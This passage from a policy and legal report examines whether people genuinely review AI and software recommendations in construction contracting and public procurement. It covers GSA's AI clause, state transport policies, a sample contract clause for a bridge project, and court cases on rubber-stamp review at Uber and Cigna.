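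This is more specific about records than most of the engineering rules, but it has an exception for automated or high-volume work. The firm usually doesn't have to examine each output, but must check random samples at regular intervals. Suppose its software values 400 subcontractors' claims a month and gets eight wrong, and a surveyor checks a random sample of 20. The chance that the sample includes any of the eight is about one in three. Over several months the surveyor would probably discover that the tool makes mistakes, but the bridge subcontractor's claim has only a 5% chance of being checked this month.

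Before using AI that materially affects the service, firms must also tell clients in writing when and why they will use it. The surveyor's client is the contractor or the agency, so the subcontractor may not be told about it.

### What public owners require

California used to have a disclosure form for bidders, the Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), or STD 1000. A bidder had to report any generative AI that it or its subcontractors would use or offer, including the model's name, version and number of parameters. The bidder also had to explain how it was preventing harm to decisions about matters such as housing and employment. The form had no question about whether a person would check the output.

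The California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) has since replaced the form with written notice and a narrower test. The bidder must report generative AI that it will supply as a deliverable, or use on a deliverable that "materially impacts" a state system, the risk to the state or performance of the contract. If a bidder gives notice, the agency's chief information officer must assess the risk.

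The California Department of General Services' *Solicitations* (2025), a section of the state's contracting manual, gives the exact wording, which agencies must copy unchanged into all written solicitations. Failure to report AI can disqualify a bidder. The manual's examples are goods and services, so the wording fits a design consultant more clearly than a concrete contractor.

Under the new test, bidders don't have to report trivial uses, but they must judge what is material. At least one department, the California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation, still uses a form. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025) combines the old layout with the newer test. Contract terms at Caltrans, the state's transport department, were written for the old form and extended the notice to AI from third parties and subcontractors.

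After a bidder discloses that it uses generative AI, the state may add the California Department of Technology's *Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) to the contract. These require the contractor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of the output over time, and to share the results when the state asks. The results could show that a tool is getting worse, but measuring them would not stop a particular bad output from reaching the construction site.

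Florida's transport department is stricter about which tools people use. It published its AI policy in May 2024, among the first such departments to do so, according to the engineering firm HNTB's *Innovation in motion*. *AI and UAS Policies* (Ponnaluri, 2024) summarises the policy, which bars contractors and consultants from using unapproved AI applications when they work under contract for the department or handle its data. People must be involved throughout the use of AI, including in "reviews and decisions". The policy also requires disclosure when an AI tool generated all or part of a product, though Ponnaluri's summary does not specify who must make it. But the specific duty to validate output is meant to catch personal information, copyright problems and other legal risks, so a person could fulfil it without noticing an engineering error, such as a beam that is too thin.

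The Utah Department of Transportation (UDOT) blocked automatic transcripts in Google Meet because the program distributed them without the required human review (UDOT, 2025). UDOT tells staff to evaluate AI outputs for accuracy and expects employees who hire consultants to make sure the consultants follow the same AI standards.

Other transport departments focus on access to AI tools and the data staff put into them. The Minnesota Department of Transportation requires staff to use state-approved accounts for generative AI and to keep non-public data out of commercial tools. The Louisiana Transportation Research Center catalogued more than 60 uses of AI at state transport agencies and found that approval processes were a common theme in the policies it studied.

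The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* offers agencies a model disclosure clause. The guide, issued in May 2026, responds to a surge in bids and cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies reported a 40% increase in proposals, nearly 90% of them non-compliant. Under the clause, the vendor names each AI tool it used to prepare its bid, describes how much the tool contributed, and reports "any human review, editing, or validation". The agency may reject a bid without this disclosure. It may also question the bidder by telephone, which seems a better test of expertise than a written disclosure.

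The guide is voluntary and is presented as an idea or opinion rather than formal policy. It covers only how the vendor prepared the bid, so the bridge contractor could disclose that software drafted its proposal, win the contract, and later run the payment tool without telling anyone.

| | What must be disclosed | Approval | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's former form, 2024 | Any generative AI used or offered | No separate approval step | No question about it |
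| California's solicitation wording, 2025 | Generative AI as a deliverable or with a material impact | State may reject the bid or add terms | None specified |
| Florida's transport policy, 2024 | Products that AI made in whole or part | Needed for the application | People take part in reviews and decisions |
| Commerce guide, 2026 | AI used to prepare the bid | Not in the model clause | Vendor reports any review it did |

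Of the five documents, only Utah's notice clearly calls for human review before AI output is used, and its example is a meeting transcript. The other four contain no express rule that a person must review a contractor's AI recommendation before anyone acts on it, though Florida's comes close. The sample is small and includes nothing from a transit agency, school builder or city. Still, it supports the first half of Stites & Harbison's claim, that public projects increasingly require disclosure of AI use, much better than the second half, about prior review.

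### The bridge's three recommendations

Someone must review the design change before the contractor builds it. The lighter connection affects whether the bridge stands up, so an engineer has to be in responsible charge of the revised design. If the contractor sent the agency's engineer a finished AI drawing to stamp, she would have to treat it as a proposal, check the loads and assumptions herself, and develop the design under her own control before stamping it.

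The new work sequence usually needs no review under these rules. If the tool moves painting ahead of drainage work, the contractor may follow it. But if the tool moves up the removal of temporary supports, the half-built bridge might not be able to carry its own weight. NCEES's model law defines engineering as work that requires engineering training and could affect public safety, which should cover that change. The software may put both changes in one schedule without distinguishing them, so someone has to check whether the schedule legally requires an engineer's review.

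The payment cut usually needs no review either. Calculating what a subcontractor has earned is not engineering unless the figure depends on an engineer's judgement about the work. If the contractor's accounts office accepts the tool's figure, neither the licensing rules nor California's solicitation wording requires anyone to check it first. The answer could change in three situations:

- A chartered surveyor uses the tool to value the work. RICS's standard then requires a written decision on reliability, or random sampling if the tool produces many valuations.
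- The agency runs the tool itself, or receives its output for approval, in a state with a law like Montana's.
- The owner has a policy like Florida's that requires people to take part in decisions. It is doubtful whether such a policy reaches a payment between two private companies.

If a federal agency owned the bridge, it would also have to follow the White House memorandum on high-impact AI. A state owner would not, even if it built with federal money. The policy that the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued in July applies to the department's own personnel and components, so it does not cover state bridge agencies either.

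### Why scheduling and payment tools fall between the rules

Licensing boards regulate engineering judgement, and many in the profession see little of it in running a building site. In 2026, an NCEES task force arguing for a clearer definition of engineering practice rated the engineering judgement needed for construction oversight as low and the risk to the public as moderate. It listed contractors and inspectors as the people typically responsible. It rated the judgement needed to assess an existing structure's condition as high. An AI tool that interprets cracks in an existing bridge would therefore need an engineer, while one that reorders work on a new bridge might not.

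The task force was not discussing AI. Its rating is reasonable when an experienced site manager writes the schedule, because the manager knows, even without an engineering degree, that a crane cannot reach the far pier until the access road is finished. If software writes the schedule and the manager accepts it unread, the risk is still moderate, but nobody has applied even that practical knowledge.

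Public owners' disclosure rules can also miss these tools because of how the rules define AI. California's wording covers only generative AI, which the state defines as systems that produce synthetic text, images, audio and similar content modelled on their training data. A program that calculates dates or deducts a sum may fall outside this definition. If the contractor replaced it with a language model that proposed the same deduction and wrote a paragraph explaining it, the definition would probably apply, even though the subcontractor would lose the same amount.

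General AI statutes offer little help because they tend to cover government decisions or individuals' rights. Here, one private company pays another, and the public agency may never see the AI tool.

The gap matters more for payments than for schedules. A contractor has a reason to check scheduling software, because a bad work sequence often leaves it paying for idle crews and hired cranes. But if a software error leads it to underpay a subcontractor, the contractor keeps the money until the subcontractor objects. The subcontractor will notice the short payment but may not learn that software misread a delivery note.

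A public owner can close this gap before it chooses a contractor. Lawyers writing in AWCI Construction Dimensions recommend that contracts specify whether a person must review AI output before anyone bases a safety, design or payment decision on it. They also advise owners to address AI in the bid package, so that contractors know in advance what they will have to disclose. On this bridge, the requirement would also have to cover subcontracts. *Striking a Balance*, by Tavella and Gurr, advises general contractors to make sure that their subcontractors' use of AI complies with the contract. A subcontractor that uses AI to prepare its invoices could make the opposite mistake and claim too much.

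## How the duties are written into contracts

A public owner that wants a person to check the recommendations of a bridge contractor's software can write that duty into the prime contract, its agreement with the contractor. But the contractor may hire another firm to run the software, and that firm will probably license it from a vendor that knows nothing about the project. The subcontract and the license can each omit part of the duty.

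### From a statute to a software licence

Suppose the bridge is in a state with a law like Montana's, and the agency has to approve changes to the work sequence. A trained official must be able to reject what the software proposes. The contractor leaves scheduling to a consultant, who uses a vendor's software under the vendor's standard licence. In this example, the duty becomes narrower as it passes from the agency down to the vendor.

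| Document | Who is bound | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| State law | The agency | A trained official can reject or modify each recommendation |
| Prime contract | The contractor | Send each proposed change with the reasons and site data behind it, then wait for approval |
| Subcontract | The consultant | Send each proposed change in time for approval |
| Software licence | The vendor | Supply the software "as is", with no promise of accuracy, no duty to explain its results and no duty to announce changes |

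The software proposes removing some temporary supports four days early. The official wants to know whether the software relied on strength tests of the new concrete or on a textbook curing time. The contractor asks the consultant, who asks the vendor, who replies that the method is confidential. The official can have an engineer work out the answer from scratch, reject the proposal, or approve it on trust, which is quickest in the short term.

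The vendor's refusal to guarantee accuracy affects who pays for a mistake, but it did not cause this problem, because an official with the test results could still catch a mistake. She would be worse off with a vendor that guaranteed every date but withheld its data. A contractor that wants its reviews to work should therefore negotiate for information before negotiating a warranty.

The prime contract can't solve this simply by overriding the licence, because the vendor never signed the prime contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents companies that sell to the US government, raised this problem with a proposed federal clause on AI in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It argued that most contractors only use or adapt somebody else's language model and cannot compel the supplier to disclose the model's intermediate steps.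 It asked for a safe harbour, so that a contractor would not be liable when a supplier refused to cooperate.

A contractor can't force a vendor to provide information, but on the bridge project the contractor chose the vendor or let its consultant choose. A safe harbour would leave the agency with the risk of a tool it didn't select. It would be fairer to bar the contractor from using a tool whose vendor won't provide the information for recommendations that need review. This is harder on contractors who depend on the few companies that supply the most capable models, though they could still use those models for other work.

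### What the standard construction forms provide

Most builders start from a standard form and amend it. Area Development's *Who's Liable When AI Builds?* (2025) reported that the forms from the American Institute of Architects (AIA) and ConsensusDocs, a coalition of construction associations, were not written with AI in mind. The magazine found only one standard template that mentioned AI, which it did not name.

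*AI Is Already on Your Project. Your Contract Doesn’t Know It*, published by the law firm Frantz Ward in April 2026, takes a similar view of the AIA forms. It explains that the forms are written on the assumption that licensed professionals make the decisions, and that they do not define how much human review AI output needs. A designer must still exercise independent judgement and remains responsible for mistakes in AI-generated drawings. The forms therefore protect the bridge's design change much as licensing law does, but add no AI-specific check on the schedule or the payment cut.

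The other widely used forms are no more specific. EJCDC, a committee of American engineering societies, issued its main construction conditions in 2018. FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, and NEC, whose contracts are common on British public works, issued theirs in 2017. None of these forms has a clause on AI, so an owner who wants human review must add it to the project's special conditions.

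### When nobody reads the alert

The forms still affect AI through their rules on knowledge and notice. Suppose the bridge contractor's monitoring software reports on 3 March that the soil under the far pier is softer than the agency's survey showed. The site supervisor dismisses the alert without opening it. On 24 March the pier's foundation sinks, and the contractor wants more time and money for the repair.

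Under the American Spearin doctrine, a contractor generally isn't responsible for defects in plans the owner supplied. This protection applies only if the contractor neither knew nor had reason to know of the defect. Loring explains that the agency could argue that the alert gave the contractor "constructive knowledge", which means the law treats the contractor as knowing what it should have found out. The AIA's general conditions also require a contractor to report errors in the contract documents that it discovers or that are made "known to" it, and the agency could argue that the software made the error known.

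The alert could also start a deadline. Under FIDIC's 2017 conditions, a contractor has 28 days to give notice of a claim from when it became aware, or should have become aware, of the problem. Notice given on 10 April would be in time if the 28 days ran from 24 March, but ten days late if they ran from 3 March. NEC's early-warning duty starts when a party "becomes aware" of a matter that could raise the price or delay the work, so the contractor has a somewhat better argument that an unread alert doesn't count.

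The alert may be good evidence against the contractor yet too informal to protect the contractor's own claim. Loring doubts that a dashboard notification would meet the written notice requirement in ConsensusDocs 200, the coalition's main agreement between owner and builder.

Loring writes that courts and arbitrators increasingly treat AI as a "silent witness", but he cites no decision, and it is uncertain how far they will go. Much should depend on how useful the alerts were. A contractor could reasonably argue that one more alert proved little if the software sent 60 a day and 58 were wrong, but would find it hard to excuse ignoring one if the software sent two a month and both were usually right.

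This risk gives a contractor a bad reason to switch the monitoring off. A contract can reduce that temptation by requiring someone to assess each alert within, say, two working days, and by providing that the contractor is not treated as knowing its contents before then. Loring recommends specifying who reviews alerts, how quickly, what they must escalate and how they record the outcome. If a supervisor wrote "compared with borehole 7, no difference" on 3 March, that assessment might still have been wrong, but the contractor could show that someone had reviewed the alert.

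### Federal purchasing rules and the GSA clause

Federal agencies buy AI under memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which has applied to new solicitations since 30 September 2025. Vought told agencies to identify early whether a planned system is likely to have high-impact uses, which would trigger the White House's separate requirements for human oversight. The memorandum excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally and by its own choice, so the contractor's scheduling tool would normally fall outside it even if a federal agency owned the bridge. But Vought also told agencies to consider when to make contractors disclose such tools.

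In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, proposed to go further. The draft clause in GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which would have become 552.239-7001 in the agency's purchasing regulation (GSAR), would have required a contractor to disclose, within 30 days of winning a contract, every AI system it used to perform the work. It would also have made the contractor responsible for its AI supplier's compliance.

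The draft required the contractor to give the government a way to oversee the AI, intervene and trace what it did. The AI had to summarise any intermediate steps it worked through, explain why it sent a task to a particular model, and give links and extracts for the sources it retrieved. An official could have used that material to see whether the proposal about the supports drew on the concrete tests.

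This requirement provided for oversight of the system, so an agency could act on a recommendation before anyone had read the summary. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), which other civil-rights groups also signed, supported the requirement but asked GSA to make sure officials could use it in practice. It also asked GSA to forbid automated denials of government benefits without human review in the final clause, which would have been a stronger protection.

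Industry objected that the draft was too broad. GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to 3 April, according to GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). In June, GSA published a revised draft limited to large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the revision excused contractors from documenting trade secrets. That exception is understandable, but it could deprive a reviewer of the explanation she needs, since a vendor may regard the reasons behind its model's output as a trade secret.

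Speakers at a listening session in July also questioned the summaries, arguing that a summary of an AI system's steps may give "a false sense of security" and that officials should see the unsummarised reasoning (Alston & Bird, 2026). This seems right for important decisions, because a summary can leave out the step where the mistake occurred. For routine decisions, an official might not have time to read several pages of raw reasoning.

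The privacy rules in the June draft could also have obstructed review. They required the contractor to restrict human access to government data, which included everything the model produced. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement pointed out that a consultant's staff have to read a model's output before they can check it, and asked GSA to limit the restriction to people with access to the supplier's underlying systems. Drafters of AI clauses can catch such conflicts by checking the confidentiality terms against the review terms, which lawyers often write separately.

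### What GSA adopted

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets an agency depart from its own regulation before formal rulemaking. Officials could use the clause at once, and it took effect for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that officials may also add it to existing contracts, and that formal rulemaking dates were still unknown in October.

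The clause now applies when the government buys AI. It no longer covers tools that a contractor uses internally, unless the government receives or uses them or the contracting officer identifies them. It would therefore usually not cover the bridge contractor's scheduler, even on a GSA contract.

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause prevails over a supplier's conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours, whereas the June draft would have required it to report any known violation. Neither Will's article nor her follow-up on reactions, *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), mentions a duty to have a person review AI output before use. The follow-up quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the terms "a significant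 improvement" for protecting government data.

### The EU's model clauses

European public buyers can use model clauses for purchasing AI, which a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The clauses are optional, whereas GSA's contracting officers must include their clause where it applies.

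Like the AI Act, the EU's high-risk version requires the supplier to build the system so that people can oversee it. It can also require the supplier to help the buyer explain an individual result, including the main factors behind it and what change in the input would have produced a different one. In the bridge case, the supplier would have to tell the official that the concrete's reported strength allowed the early removal, and how much lower a reading would have ruled it out. This is more useful to a reviewer than a list of steps, because she can compare the reading with the laboratory's report.

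Neither set requires someone to approve every output before the buyer acts on it. Both are also written for public bodies buying AI, so an owner who wants to control how the bridge contractor uses its own software would have to adapt them.

### Deciding what the contract covers

A contract's AI clauses apply only to software that meets its definition of AI. GSA's clause covers language models, so it misses programs that only predict or calculate. California's wording on generative AI may miss them too. A very broad definition covers even spelling checkers, and people soon stop taking it seriously. Instead of defining AI, a bridge contract could avoid much of this by covering any software output that proposes a change to the design, the order of work or a payment.

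A clause on permitted uses lets the owner refuse a tool or allow it for only some tasks. The clause often fails when a vendor updates the software. An agency might approve a scheduling package in January and find in June that it now also recommends deductions from subcontractors' pay. The owner should therefore approve a named use of a tool, so that any feature added later needs separate approval.

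A disclosure clause requires the contractor to tell the owner which tools it uses, but GSA's March draft allowed disclosure 30 days after award, when an agency could no longer choose another bidder. A separate duty to label each AI output helps people further down the chain, such as the subcontractor facing the payment cut. These labels are easy to lose, since a clerk may accidentally leave one out when copying the figure into a new spreadsheet.

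### The reviewer, the approval and the record

A clause naming the reviewer makes one person responsible, so that nobody assumes somebody else checked. It fails if the named person leaves or has a reason to approve. For example, the contractor's accounts manager may know the payment system well, but he has a reason to approve a recommended cut if it improves the accounts he answers for. The clause could instead name a role, require knowledge of the site, and provide a deputy for holidays. It should also give the reviewer power to stop the recommendation without a manager's consent.

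A clause requiring approval before use can keep an error from reaching the site. Area Development recommends that licensed professionals review and approve all AI-generated output before anyone uses it. That wording is too broad for a project where software also summarises emails, and few payment disputes need an engineer. A rule covering only changes to design, safety, sequence and payment would leave reviewers enough time to check each change.

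Another part of the contract can defeat this clause. Construction contracts sometimes treat a document as approved if nobody objects within a fixed period. If that provision also covers AI recommendations, they can be approved without anyone reviewing them. Software connected directly to equipment can also act before a person reviews its decision. Loring imagines a monitoring system that takes a crane out of service during a concrete pour because of corrupted sensor data. The contract could let the software stop the crane at once but require a person to approve the restart, as with an automatic gas valve.

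Records let the owner check later whether the review happened, but the vendor may hold them and delete them when the licence ends. This can happen even under a careful contract. GSA's March draft counted logs and outputs as government data and required the contractor to delete all such data at the end of the contract unless the government directed otherwise. The agency had a right to export the data first, but someone would have to remember to do it. A dispute over the bridge's foundations could begin years after the licence ends, so the contract should set its own retention period for the records.

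### Changes to the software and the companies further down

Reviewers learn a tool's weaknesses by working with it, and an update can suddenly make that knowledge wrong. GSA's final clause requires notice within seven days of a material change that makes the model's output materially worse or more biased. Under the March draft, the seven days ran from when the contractor identified the change. A tool that makes 30 proposals a day would make 210 in that time, and the problem might already have gone unnoticed for weeks.

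The June draft also required 30 days' notice before planned changes such as replacing the model. Alston & Bird record complaints that both periods were commercially impracticable. The complaint has some merit for security fixes, which a vendor may need to install the same day. On the bridge project, the contractor could let the fix go ahead and have the reviewer test the new version on a fixed set of old schedules before anyone relied on it.

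A flow-down clause extends these duties to subcontractors, but it has to be written into a contract with them. Some AI companies publish "open-weight" models, meaning that anyone can download a model's numerical settings and run it. A contractor that uses such a model may have no agreement with its publisher beyond a public licence. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called GSA's proposed flow-down to these publishers unworkable.

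GSA largely agreed, and the final clause flows down only to subcontractors that handle government data. That limit makes sense for confidentiality but is less suited to human review, because the company that trained the model may be the only one that knows where it tends to fail, even if it never handles the government's data. According to Will, the prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. But even careful vetting can't produce information that nobody has published, so the contractor would have to test the model itself or choose another.

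Copying a clause word for word into a subcontract can also leave no one naming a reviewer. If the subcontract on the bridge repeats that "the Contractor" must name one, the consultant may assume this means the main contractor, while the main contractor believes it has passed the duty to the consultant.

### Warranty, indemnity and insurance

A warranty gives the owner a claim if something the contractor promised turns out to be untrue. A contractor using a vendor's model is poorly placed to warrant that AI output will be accurate, because it can't control the model's accuracy and the vendor has probably disclaimed it. The contractor can control whether a named person checks each recommendation against the site records. A warranty that these checks were done is also easier to enforce, because the owner can ask for evidence of them without having to prove what the software should have concluded.

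A liability cap elsewhere in the contract can limit an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose the vendor caps its total liability at a year's fees of $24,000, and a faulty schedule leaves crews and cranes idle at a cost of $300,000. The contractor can recover at most 8% of its loss from the vendor, even if the indemnity covers all of it. Under GSA's final clause, which also contains a cap, a contractor whose AI contract ends because of its own default pays at most 25% of the affected order towards the cost of shutting the system down.

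Colorado's new law on automated decisions voids any contract term that indemnifies a party for its own discriminatory acts involving such decisions. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, explain that developers and deployers may both be liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided according to their relative responsibility.

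That law covers hiring decisions but not the bridge's payment cut. Suppose a Colorado contractor chooses welders using software that unlawfully rejects older applicants. A court awards one of them $100,000 and assigns 70% of the fault to the contractor, which told the software to favour recent graduates, and 30% to the developer. The contractor would owe $70,000 and the developer $30,000, and neither could use a clause in the licence to pass its share to the other.

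This gives each company a reason to prevent discrimination that it could otherwise pay someone else to accept liability for. But the act does not make either company pay the other's share, so if the developer went bankrupt, the welder might never receive the last $30,000. The act also protects a developer if a business uses its product for a purpose it was not sold for, so a contractor that used a scheduling tool for hiring could bear the whole loss. Marmor and colleagues' summary describes no limit on indemnities for ordinary mistakes, such as a misread invoice, and the parties could still agree who pays for those.

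Insurance matters because a company's promise to pay is worth little if it lacks the money. Frantz Ward warns that professional liability policies are designed around human error and may not clearly cover AI-related mistakes. Cyber policies usually cover data breaches, but Loring notes that they may exclude bad business decisions based on false AI output. A clause that only requires the contractor to "maintain insurance" could therefore leave both kinds of loss uncovered. The owner should ask the insurer in writing whether the policy covers losses from AI recommendations and whether that cover depends on human review. Loring adds that surety companies, which guarantee that a contractor will finish the job, are still working out how to treat delays caused by AI scheduling errors.

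### A clause for the bridge

The following sample clause would cover the bridge's three recommendations. A lawyer would have to fit it to the state's law and the rest of the contract.

> 1. A Recommendation is any change that software proposes to the design, the order of work or a payment.
> 2. Nobody may act on a Recommendation until the reviewer named in Schedule A approves it in writing. Silence is not approval. Software may stop work to prevent injury, but only the reviewer may restart it.
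> 3. Before approving a Recommendation, the reviewer must compare it with a project record that the software did not produce, and write down which record it was and what it showed.
> 4. The Contractor may use only software whose supplier has agreed to give the reviewer the inputs and main reasons for each Recommendation, and to notify the reviewer of any material change.
> 5. An approval that does not comply with paragraph 3 has no effect. The Contractor must pay for any delay or repair that results, and repay any money it withheld, with interest.
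> 6. The Contractor must include equivalent duties in every subcontract connected with a Recommendation, and name who performs each one.

Paragraph 6 helps the subcontractor facing the payment cut. The subcontractor is not a party to the prime contract, so without this paragraph it would probably have no claim under that contract. Paragraph 4 requires the contractor to settle the licence before relying on the software.

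If a contractor's reviewer approves 200 schedule changes in an hour, she has an average of 18 seconds for each. All 200 approvals would probably still satisfy a clause requiring only that "a person must approve" each change.

Under paragraph 3, the reviewer's approvals count only if she recorded what she compared. If the entries are blank, the approvals have no effect, and the agency doesn't need to guess what she was thinking. If she pasted "daily report checked" 200 times, she has not recorded what the report showed. She could paste a more specific false entry, such as "daily report, 14 June, no conflict". But the agency can open that report, and if it shows that the crane was broken, her approval of a lift that afternoon is hard to defend.

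However, the clause also catches a reviewer who did nothing wrong. Two days of heavy rain might push back 200 tasks at once. She checks the site's rain log and sees that nobody could have worked. Read literally, paragraph 3 makes her write that down 200 times, which would teach her to paste. The clause needs another paragraph:

> 7. The reviewer may make one entry for Recommendations that share a cause, but must check separately any that affects temporary supports, lifting or public traffic.

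If ten of the 200 tasks fall into those categories, she could spend five minutes on the rain log and five on each of those ten tasks, and finish in 55 minutes. Approving 200 changes in an hour would then be reasonable, and her record would show why.

The main weakness now is that the software may sort tasks incorrectly. If it labels the removal of temporary supports as painting, the change will be approved along with the other rain delays. The contractor's engineer should therefore mark the dangerous tasks by hand before work starts, and the software should not be able to remove the marks. If the engineer forgets to mark a task, the reviewer could still approve a change to it without a separate check.

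## How courts and regulators judge whether a review was real

If a dispute over the bridge reached court, the judge would have the reviewer's 200 approvals and her log entries, but no direct evidence of how carefully she considered each change. Both sides would have to argue from indirect evidence, as ride-hailing drivers, patients and a convicted man in Wisconsin have had to do.

### Evidence that someone looked

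| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Two seconds is too short to read a ten-page file | A file can stay open for ten minutes while the reviewer is on the phone |
| Material opened | The reviewer had more than the score in front of her | Opening a document isn't reading it |
| Written reasons | She considered this case, if the reasons mention its facts | She can paste them or have software write them |
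| Overrides | She sometimes disagreed | A very accurate tool also produces few overrides |
| Power to refuse | She could have disagreed | Her manager may penalise her for doing so |

Override rates are the easiest of these to misread. Suppose the bridge contractor's payment tool makes 5,000 recommendations in a year and the reviewer rejects none. If the tool is wrong 1% of the time, it made 50 mistakes, and catching even half of them would have produced 25 rejections, so zero is very hard to explain. But if the tool makes one mistake in 10,000 recommendations, a careful reviewer would probably reject nothing. Anyone relying on an override rate therefore also needs an estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

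### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, and the company deactivated an account only after two employees on its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first court ruling. That court accepted this as human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers. The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had named a team and a voting rule, but it had not shown what the two employees knew, what qualified them to judge fraud or what they did with each case. No one from Uber had spoken to the drivers before deactivating them, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A conversation might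 have mattered a great deal, because a driver may have an innocent explanation for a pattern that looks fraudulent.

The finding depended on evidence about individual drivers. The law firm BDK Advokati reports in *Uber judgment* that three of the four drivers won, and that the fourth had not sufficiently shown that Uber was wrong to refuse his request for information.

Human review mattered less in the linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The drivers wanted information about their fraud scores, their earnings profiles and how Ola allocated rides. According to WageIndicator, the court had to decide whether the scores, profiles and ride allocation significantly affected drivers and whether Ola could rely on an exception. In 2021 the lower court had already found that Ola's software deducted money from a driver's pay with no human involved, so there was no review to assess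 as real or symbolic. A third ruling covered Uber's matching, pricing and ratings.

A foundation representing drivers has a collective action pending on similar grounds. It alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention, in breach of Article 22 (summarised in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*). The claim raises a practical difficulty that the deactivations did not, because nobody could check the price of every ride before a driver accepts it.

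### Regulators who acted on the design

In 2021 Portugal's data-protection authority, the CNPD, objected to a university's use of software that monitored students during online exams and flagged suspicious behaviour. Teachers were to decide whether to investigate a student or cancel an exam, but the CNPD was concerned that, without clear guidance on what the software's scores meant, they could routinely confirm them. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber offers little guidance on token involvement by comparison, because it concerned decisions with no human involvement.

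The authority could act before a teacher failed a student unfairly. That is an advantage over a court case, which usually begins after someone has suffered harm. But a regulator acting this early has to predict how reviewers will behave, and some teachers might have questioned the software without being told to.

Austria's data-protection authority stopped the public employment service from using a similar prediction, a software estimate of jobseekers' chances of finding work, because it feared that advisers would simply adopt the estimates. An administrative court lifted the ban in 2020 because the advisers had the final say. In December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that the advisers' formal power to decide was not enough and that the lower court had to examine how strongly the estimates influenced what they did.

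### Cigna and the 1.2 seconds

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches without opening patients' files. They used a process called PxDx, which compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. Over two months in 2022, the doctors allegedly denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna calls the report misleading, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

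The arithmetic is simple:

- 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours.
- 300,000 denials at five minutes each take 1.5 million minutes, or 25,000 hours.

One person works about 320 hours in two months. Cigna would have needed about 78 full-time doctors to do the five-minute reviews, but less than a third of one doctor's time for the reviews it allegedly did.

The average could hide some careful reviews, but even if the doctors had spent all 100 hours on difficult claims, at five minutes each, they would have reviewed only 1,200, or 0.4% of the denials. Cigna could argue more persuasively that a mismatch between two billing codes does not need a five-minute review. That may be true of a clerical mismatch, but the argument is weaker when the insurer denies a claim because it considers the treatment unnecessary.

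No court has found that the figures are correct. The main ruling so far is the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. It came at a stage when a judge assumes most of the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The plaintiffs said their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna answered that a medical director had decided, because its doctors used PxDx.

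The judge rejected that interpretation, holding that the plan's plain language does not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". This ruling on the promise's meaning would help other patients with similar plans, but it has not been proved that Cigna's doctors only pushed a button. The judge also reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm, so the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a breach of the California statute that reserves medical refusals to clinicians. Cigna (2025) denies in its formal answer that PxDx is an "algorithm".

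Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about the review process because they could not show that Cigna had used PxDx on them. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that none existed for these three. The three plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but had no evidence to contradict her. A patient can therefore lose before anyone examines the quality of the review, because the insurer holds the records of which process it used.

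Another plaintiff left the case on 12 August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two. By then Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposes that the plaintiffs have until 29 October to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna have until 11 January 2027 to reply. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

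### UnitedHealth and a sentence in its policies

UnitedHealth told members in its policies that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The families suing it allege that a program called nH Predict made those decisions instead. The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care she will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum says the program only supports care planning and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

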